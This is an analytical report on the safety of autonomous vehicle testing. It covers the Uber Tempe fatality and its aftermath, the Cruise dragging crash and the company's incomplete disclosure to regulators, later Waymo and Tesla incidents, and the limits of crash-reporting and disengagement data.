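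A test programme should also expect mistakes like hers. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that more than 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 percent happen in the dark. He said that people share responsibility for their own safety, but also called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

The NTSB issued six recommendations:

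- NHTSA should require every company testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment.
- NHTSA should evaluate these assessments continually and determine whether each company has appropriate safeguards, including monitoring of its safety drivers.
- Arizona should require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive safety drivers.
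- Arizona should have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same application and review process.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

The federal recommendations addressed a voluntary scheme that few companies had joined. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent NHTSA a self-assessment, while 62 had received testing permits in California alone. NHTSA published no evaluation of the self-assessments.

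### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, its cars drove only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and set up a separate safety department.

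Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and allowed braking to build four times as fast.

The lower speed was itself a major safeguard. At 25 mph and with the new braking limits, the car could stop in about 11 metres. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but it had driven the cars at no more than 25 mph. The result therefore doesn't show whether removing the delay would have caused dangerous braking at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had tested in Tempe.

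### The prosecutions

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. The attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation but gave no reasons in the letter announcing this. Polk also warned that the crash video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

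The Maricopa office then took the case back to decide whether to charge Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The court sentenced her to three years' supervised probation and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

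At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone, according to Newsday (2023).

Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. In an earlier court filing, *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that the grand jury should have compared her with someone else monitoring an automated car, not with someone driving an ordinary one. If many reasonable people become inattentive in that job, as the experiments suggest, this comparison would make a lapse easier to excuse. It would not necessarily excuse choosing to watch television, if she did so. Because of her plea, no trial jury had to consider the question.

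### Four explanations of the crash

Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). The NTSB's findings largely support this, since Vasquez, the driver, was looking away for almost all the time when a person could have acted. Her lawyers objected that the NTSB listed her conduct only ninth and tenth among its 19 findings. But the findings are listed in the order of the report's analysis, not ranked, and the statement of probable cause begins with her.

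Blaming Vasquez does not explain why her inattention was enough to kill someone. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had already caught 18 other safety drivers using phones. Replacing her would have reduced the risk only if the new driver was more attentive.

The replay suggests that software with better prediction would have prevented the crash even with Vasquez looking down. But the software's failure alone doesn't show that the test was badly run, because unfinished software will make mistakes and the reason for testing is to find them. The stronger criticism is that Uber let software with a foreseeable weakness drive at 45 mph at night and also restricted its ability to brake.

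The safety culture explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the first two, because it connects the empty seat, the unwatched videos and the missing safety manager. It is also harder to test. The NTSB did not compare Uber with other developers, so it could not show that companies with better safety cultures had fewer crashes. Some of its evidence also had no direct connection to Herzberg's death. For example, it criticised Uber's patchy drug testing and weak fatigue policy, but found that neither drugs nor fatigue had impaired Vasquez. The evidence that specific safeguards were missing is much stronger than the evidence that a poor safety culture caused the crash.

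Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission or describe its safeguards. Under an order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, a company had to send the state a statement about safety only if it tested with nobody in the car. Uber's cars always had someone inside, so it never sent one. Arizona had promoted its light regulation to attract developers. In a 2016 press release that Vasquez's lawyers quote, the governor told Uber that "California may not want you, but we do".

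A review could have questioned Uber's reliance on one person in the car, but this might not have prevented the crash. A few months after the crash, partly in response to Herzberg's death, Pennsylvania adopted voluntary guidance asking companies that tested above 25 mph to use either two people or one with enhanced training. Uber could have followed this guidance with one person in the car by providing the enhanced training. Pennsylvania also asked for measures against inattention, which might have led to regular video checks. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well any state's rules worked.

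An attentive driver, better prediction or working automatic emergency braking would each probably have saved Herzberg, so showing that one of them failed does not rule out the others as causes. The evidence is strongest for the driver and the two braking systems, where investigators could calculate times and distances. It is weakest for state oversight, because nobody can know what Uber would have written in an application or how Arizona would have responded.

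### What the case cannot show about other fleets

One death is too little data to estimate with any precision how dangerous Uber's testing was per mile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of deaths over the same distance runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Investigators also studied Uber because someone had died, so its record can't be treated as typical of other developers.

Uber's earlier crashes gave little sign of the danger. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, a pedestrian damaged a stationary test car. In the other two, the test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. The company could have concluded from these crashes that other people were the main problem. Cases where a safety driver braked for a jaywalker would have been more informative, but they don't appear in a list of crashes.

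The investigation also can't show how common Uber's weaknesses were at other companies. Another company might have used one safety driver and seldom checked its videos, but if nobody died, the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate. Even within Uber, the 34 percent figure describes one person on one trip. The video checks can't show whether it was typical, because Uber mostly did them after receiving a complaint.

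The software faults were in a particular version of Uber's system, and other developers may have handled changes of classification differently. Those developers could replay recorded crossings to check whether their software keeps an object's history when its classification changes. They could also review a random sample of their existing videos to check whether their safety drivers were watching the road.

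## Crash investigations since Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe had a safety driver, who was looking away. In the best-documented robotaxi crashes since then, nobody was in the car, so the software also had to control what the car did after a collision. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while attempting to pull over.

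### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars, carrying no passengers, set off from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

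The most detailed evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and later published in a filing with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. The timeline below also draws on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the events from both reports.

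| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
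| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | The car moves off again with her underneath |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

### Why the car drove on

After the impact, most of the woman's body was hidden from the Cruise car's lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The car's collision detection system wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car's response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

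The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop. If the car had located the impact correctly, or if its map had been correct, it would probably have stayed where it was.

The car dragged her about 6 metres. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

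Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the crash. As in Tempe, the software had trouble classifying a pedestrian, but that was not why the car drove on. Cruise's collision system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it could respond to her without recognising her as one, provided it had located her correctly.

### Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her

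Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. Koopman, citing a more detailed part of the same analysis, says the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane.

The recorded speeds support Koopman. A car braking at 7 to 9 m/s² from 18.4 mph stops in about 4 to 5 metres, and the Cruise car had 6.6 metres. It therefore had 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to begin full braking, but its software took about half a second to send the command. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the place where it later hit her, so reacting to that first collision would have left far more room. These figures are rough. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's report, so outsiders can't check every assumption behind the report's more cautious conclusion.

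The car could also have approached more slowly. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the woman and the Nissan collided, the software also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. It did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, or for how that could affect the car's own lane.

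### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise then briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because they had decided to rely on the video to show it.

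Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman, and did not correct this account after they learned that the car had dragged her. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the first omission to a paralegal working with little oversight, but Koopman found in the firm's report that a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

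The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which the department had learned of from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". NHTSA had received the full video within hours of its meeting, and city police, fire and transport officials had seen it and discussed the dragging with Cruise, which is some evidence against a deliberate cover-up.

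But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) adds that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The finding that Cruise did not intend to deceive therefore rests mainly on Cruise's own documents and its employees' memories.

The delay mattered for Cruise's reputation and also for people on the street, because the company kept its other driverless cars in traffic for three weeks after the crash, until the suspension. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also paid the woman roughly $10 million in a settlement, and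 GM closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

Koopman argues that Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, led to the shutdown. This is plausible because the suspension order cited the poor disclosure. But the dragging of the pedestrian also exposed a serious fault that regulators could have acted on even if Cruise had disclosed the crash fully.

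### A similar crash in Dallas

In a similar crash in August 2026, a man was crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas, Texas, away from a crosswalk when an SUV driver hit him at about 35 mph and threw him roughly 9 metres into an oncoming driverless Waymo. He died in hospital.

Waymo's car had been travelling at 24 mph and detected the man from about 45 metres away as he stepped into the far side of the road. It slowed in case he crossed into its lane, and was down to 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. It then stopped and stayed there. Brad Ideas' *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, which gives these details, reports that police blamed nobody and argues that contact at 5 mph was unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries.

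The speeds and distances come from Waymo, but police also said, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, that the first collision pushed the man into the Waymo and that the Waymo stopped. If Waymo's figures are accurate, the Dallas car, unlike the Cruise car, slowed because of a pedestrian who was not yet in its path and stayed still after the collision. The comparison isn't exact, because the man hit the side of the Waymo and did not end up underneath it.

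Brad Ideas also discusses whether the Waymo could have stopped before the man reached it. At 24 mph, it needed about 9 metres to stop under full braking. But it had traffic behind it, and people often cross roads this way without being hit. Making an emergency stop for all of them would create a different danger.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The child got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front.

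The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, but hit the child near its right headlight and then stopped almost immediately. The child fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

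Waymo says an attentive human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its own car did, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings neither confirm nor refute this claim because they do not include the impact speed or a probable cause.

Waymo's comparison also seems to cover only how quickly the car and a human would have braked, not how fast they should have been going. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, noted that the crash happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A cautious human might have slowed well below the limit there. Once its brakes are fully applied, a car decelerating at 7 m/s² stops in about 4 metres from 17 mph and about 1.4 metres from 10 mph. A lower speed might therefore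 prevent a collision with a child who runs out, where fast reactions alone might only reduce the harm.

### The robotaxi crash in Zhuzhou

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, in the Chinese province of Hunan, and both needed intensive care. Ngo (2025) reported in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* that, according to local authorities, the car had just passed a pedestrian crossing. The operator was Hello, a bike-sharing company that had entered the robotaxi business that June and planned to deploy up to 50,000 cars by 2027, according to The Wire China.

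One of the pedestrians was stuck under the car until bystanders and police lifted it. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, police gathered evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, and the local service remained suspended. The database gives no cause for the crash. The available evidence is mostly videos, news reports and brief official statements, so it can't show whether the software failed to detect the pedestrians, mispredicted their movement or braked too late.

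A passenger had reported another collision eight days earlier. She said her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle and then drove on for about 200 metres to her destination, although Chinese traffic rules require drivers to stop at once. Customer service told her a safety operator had intervened, but she had noticed no sign of it, according to Jiemian's *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*.

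If her account is right, Hello had a warning that its cars or its operators did not respond properly to a collision. That would be a reason to pause and investigate, though nothing published so far connects that collision to the crash on 6 December. Caixin Global (2025) reported fears that the crash would set back robotaxis across China, where some large cities had begun to ease their restrictions.

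### Why first reports can be wrong

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Three days later, the Associated Press's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. The woman's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the system had failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026).

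In *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB confirmed from the car's electronic data that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, but had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Notebookcheck reports that the driver faces a manslaughter charge.

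The driver had engaged the system, as the first reports said, but that does not establish that the software caused the crash. The NTSB's preliminary findings are strong evidence that the software did not set the car's speed. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the accelerator.

Tesla's head of AI had said the same about the accelerator in June, three weeks before the NTSB, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Tesla's early account of the Katy crash was right on this point, and the driver's was misleading. After the San Francisco crash, however, the developer's early account left out the most important fact. Investigators need the car's data to check both drivers' and developers' accounts, because neither group is a neutral witness.

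A Tesla "reportedly" in Full Self-Driving mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California, on the morning of 22 October 2026, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). The story appeared within hours, too soon for investigators to have established whether the software was in control.

Both Teslas were private cars with a driver-assistance system, so neither drive counted as a test of an automated driving system under California's rules. The crashes still affect how the public and regulators judge such tests, especially when headlines call both technologies "self-driving".

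### Whether a person on board would have helped

The San Francisco crash makes the strongest case for a safety driver. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Even a distracted safety driver would probably have noticed the car hitting someone. The Cruise car took 1.8 seconds to stop and then dragged the woman for another 7 seconds, which was enough time for a safety driver to brake.

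A safety driver might also have prevented the first impact, though Exponent thought that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the woman. Exponent says that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. Someone who braked 1.5 seconds after the Nissan hit her would have had about 11 metres left and needed about 5 to stop. But the Nissan hit her in the next lane, where glare or the car's windscreen pillar could have hidden the collision, and few drivers would expect it to throw someone in front of them.

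In Santa Monica, a safety driver could have done little after the child appeared, because a car at 17 mph travels more than 11 metres in 1.5 seconds. Slowing the car near the school before any hazard appeared would have been the most useful action. Safety drivers may not do this, because a car driving below the speed limit doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

The Katy crash shows that a person with access to the pedals can also cause a crash. A safety driver protects against the software's mistakes but may make others, so the developer needs to decide how easily each control should override the software.

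Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was dragging the woman. Remote staff can also make the wrong decision when they have time. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent for help. According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No" to the car's prompt, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the bus.

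### Which failures developers could have foreseen

The exact sequence of the San Francisco crash, which Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical", would have been hard to predict. But Cruise had foreseen that its cars might hit pedestrians, because it had programmed different responses to front and side impacts. It failed to plan for the car being wrong about where the person was.

Koopman recommends that after any collision, the car should wait briefly for a remote assistant and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. This rule doesn't require engineers to anticipate every strange crash, but it means cars will sometimes block traffic after a minor bump. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because the city had criticised them for getting stuck.

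Waymo's car in Santa Monica behaved much as Koopman recommends, staying in its lane until a remote agent gave it directions. The agent also called the emergency services, whereas Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had done so. One crash can't show that Waymo's cars always respond this way, or that Waymo learned this response from Cruise's experience.

A child running out from between cars is one of the most familiar hazards in driving, and Waymo's software did react to it. It is harder to decide how much to slow down for children who might appear. Developers can study this in simulation before they send cars past a school. They can vary the car's speed and the moment the child becomes visible, then choose a speed at which the car can usually stop.

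## Records of test fleets with a person on board

Crash investigations can't show how often test cars hurt people. To tell whether testing with a safety driver is more dangerous to others than ordinary driving, researchers need to know how many crashes the cars had and how far they drove. Companies in the United States must report many of their crashes to the federal government, but not how many miles their cars drive.

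The available records suggest that supervised test cars have had fewer ordinary crashes per mile than human drivers. The best evidence for this comes from Waymo. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies, and the supervised miles on record are far too few to show whether testing causes more deaths than ordinary driving.

### Waymo's 2020 study

The study by Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver on board, plus 65,000 driverless miles. The team listed every contact, however slight, between a Waymo car and anything else. Because this list omits crashes that the safety driver prevented, the team also simulated what would have happened after each disengagement if the software had stayed in control.

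| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Possible injury, airbag deployed | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the study counts only the simulated versions because they were worse. The cars therefore had 20 real contacts, 19 of them with a safety driver on board.

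Human drivers would probably have had more crashes than Waymo's test cars over the same distance. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated that drivers in the Phoenix area had about 4.6 police-reported crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. At that rate, they would have had about 28 crashes, compared with Waymo's 19 contacts, which include some that nobody would report to the police. The years differ, but the comparison suggests that Waymo's testing in Phoenix did not cause more crashes than ordinary driving.

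According to the simulations, safety drivers prevented 27 contacts and made two others milder, so without them there would have been 46 contacts instead of 19. They also prevented or made less severe five of the seven crashes that would have set off an airbag.

Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, and in 14 of the 18 that actually happened, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A driver who runs into the back of a test car can be hurt even if the crash was their fault. The test car's behaviour can also contribute. In one simulated crash, the Waymo braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the vehicle behind hit it at 16 mph. The study attributes the crash to the other driver's speed and following distance.

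The simulated results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Waymo simulated its car's path and checked whether it overlapped with the recorded path of anyone nearby. If the paths overlapped, Waymo replaced the other person's recorded path with a predicted reaction, such as braking or swerving after a delay. The model predicted only one reaction for each situation, but people's reactions vary. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 10 metres, which can turn a near miss into a crash.

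In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane. Waymo assumed that the driver was drunk or exhausted and would not react, so in the simulation the oncoming vehicle hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If the simulated driver had swerved, the study would have counted one fewer serious crash.

The method could also miss crashes. If a pedestrian stepped back because the safety driver took over and sounded the horn, the pedestrian's recorded path would not overlap with the simulated car's. The study would then count no contact, even though the pedestrian might have kept walking if the software had stayed in control. Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell how much such assumptions changed the total.

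### Why disengagements are a poor measure of safety

For years, California required companies to report their test miles and disengagements, and people often compared companies by dividing the miles by the disengagements. California DMV (2026), published in February, gives the figures for the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the developer Nuro's miles per disengagement had fallen from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and argued that robotaxis using its technology were unproven.

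The fall may have occurred because Nuro's software got worse, because Nuro moved its tests to busier streets, or because it told its safety drivers to take over sooner. The last two could be signs of a responsible test programme.

A company can also raise its average miles per disengagement by doing more of its testing on easier roads. Suppose its software needs a disengagement every 500 miles in the city centre and every 5,000 miles in the suburbs. In the first year, it drives 50,000 miles in each and has 110 disengagements, or one every 909 miles. In the second year, it drives 10,000 miles in the centre and 90,000 in the suburbs, and has 38 disengagements, or one every 2,632 miles. The average has almost tripled, although the software is the same.

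Telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over would have a similar effect and would put bystanders in more danger.

Most disengagements would not have led to a crash anyway. In the Phoenix study, Waymo found no simulated contact after more than 99.9 percent of them. It found 29 simulated contacts, about one every 210,000 miles, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. California's definition excluded many harmless disengagements, but the company had to judge which ones to exclude.

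The reports had one advantage over the federal system because they included miles driven. A sudden drop in one company's figure could also be a reason to investigate, though it would not be enough to draw a conclusion.

California replaced this measure in its 2026 rules. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted to avoid reporting large numbers of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Companies must now report system failures instead, as well as immobilised vehicles, but they still have to decide whether a takeover followed a system failure. According to the legal website Inside Global Tech, since July 2026 police have also been able to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours. This gives the state some information that doesn't come from the companies.

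### Federal crash reporting in 2026

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, which now names 106 manufacturers and operators. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a crash on a public road can be reportable if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if a safety driver took over at the last moment.

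The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an automated driving system, it must also report within five days if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they meet any of these conditions:

- The damage is likely to exceed $1,000.
- The automated car was the only vehicle involved.
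- The automated car hit another vehicle or an object, rather than being hit.

The record has never included near misses, and since NHTSA changed the rules in June 2025, it has also left out most minor collisions in which someone else hits the automated car.

The most important omission from the reports is the number of miles driven. NHTSA declined to require mileage in 2026 because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It can request mileage when it opens an investigation. This makes sense for finding defects, because a crash like the one in San Francisco can reveal a serious fault however far the fleet has driven. But the reports alone can't show whether testing is more dangerous than ordinary driving, or whether a company's cars are getting safer. NHTSA could add a mileage requirement when it turns the order into a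 permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed updates and duplicates. They also found that nearly all the written descriptions had some information blacked out, and that the form doesn't record whether the software or the person was in control immediately before the impact.

The team counted 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024, after removing incidents that were not really crashes or did not involve the automation. Nobody died in any of them. A driver was on board in 247 of the crashes, and the team judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 53 of these 247 to the police.

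Although the miles are missing, it is possible to calculate how far the fleets would have had to drive for 53 crashes to match the human rate. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles:

53 / 4.06 ≈ 13 million miles

If the fleets drove more than 13 million supervised miles in those three and a half years, they crashed less often than human drivers. They probably drove that far, since companies in California alone logged more than 9 million test miles in a single later year, although some of those miles may have been driverless. Waymo's supervised cars had 25 crashes, so by the same calculation they would have needed to drive more than about 6 million miles to crash less often than human drivers. Waymo drove roughly that far around Phoenix in 2019 alone.

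This estimate is rough because the test cars did not all drive in those cities or stay off motorways, but it fits an earlier result. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by two of them, which found that the Google programme's crash rate was 64 percent lower than human drivers'. Almost all of Google's test cars had a safety driver at the time.

Neither result rules out a dangerous company among the safer ones. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer the mileage needed to calculate their driverless cars' crash rates. A low rate of ordinary crashes is also limited evidence about deaths. Uber's 37 earlier incidents gave little warning of the fatal crash in Tempe. Even if the fleets drove 30 million supervised miles between 2021 and 2024, human drivers would have caused only about 0.36 deaths on average over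 that distance, so the absence of deaths is unsurprising.

### Safety drivers injured by sudden braking

The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so someone can be badly hurt in a test car without appearing in the crash record. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that the records included at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Many of the drivers had whiplash or sprains from sudden braking and swerving.

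Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo braked for no clear reason. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes because the software had detected something that wasn't there.

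Nobody can tell how dangerous the job is from these 24 injuries without knowing the miles driven or hours worked. The injuries still matter to bystanders, because a car that brakes hard enough to injure the person inside can also cause the vehicle behind to hit it.

Some hard braking is justified. Richman also reports that a Waymo braked so sharply for children in its path that the safety driver missed 175 days of work. That braking may have saved a child's life. Developers could protect their staff by limiting how hard the car brakes, but Uber had restricted its software's braking in Tempe to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Reducing the false alarms is safer. California's new reports on hard braking could help show whether companies are reducing them, if the reports separate needless braking from braking for a real hazard.

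### Tesla's Robotaxi service

Tesla began its Robotaxi service with human monitors in the cars. The safety driver who reportedly fell asleep in San Francisco in 2025 was working for this service. According to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026), Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California that year, for the sixth year in a row. Tesla's supervised software is a Level 2 system, which the state's testing rules don't cover, so California's disengagement reports don't show how often Tesla's monitors had to intervene.

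By August 2026, Tesla had removed the monitors from at least some of its cars in Austin, Texas. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a passenger's video of a driverless car that crept back and forth in front of a row of plastic posts and then drove through them. Tesla's head of AI had told investors shortly before that the service had an "impeccable safety record".

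Outsiders cannot measure how much difference withdrawing the monitors made, because Tesla does not publish the miles driven with and without them. A fair comparison would require crashes per mile for both, on similar streets and with similar software.

The first figures for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, are just as hard to interpret. It had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). If each car drove 100 miles a day, a fleet of 50 would have had about 27 crashes per million miles, roughly eight times the national rate for vehicles in police-reported crashes, while a fleet of 1,000 would have had about 1.3, well below that rate. Both fleet sizes are invented, and the federal count includes some crashes that people would not report to the police.

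*Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened during faster trials with a test driver on board. Higher speeds make injuries more likely whoever is in the car, so these crashes don't show that the test drivers made the cars more dangerous.

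*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, argues that Robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so the claim depends on the analyst's source for it. Richman reports that a former Tesla employee also called the company's testing in Texas "dangerous", citing collisions and a lack of oversight. Both accounts are reasons for regulators to ask Tesla for its data, but they don't establish a crash rate.

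Dangerous driving does not appear in crash records unless it causes a crash. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review of an estimated 1,000 vehicles on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not found that the allegation is true. If it is, the cars could have endangered children for months without adding to the crash record.

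### Whether companies should share near-crashes

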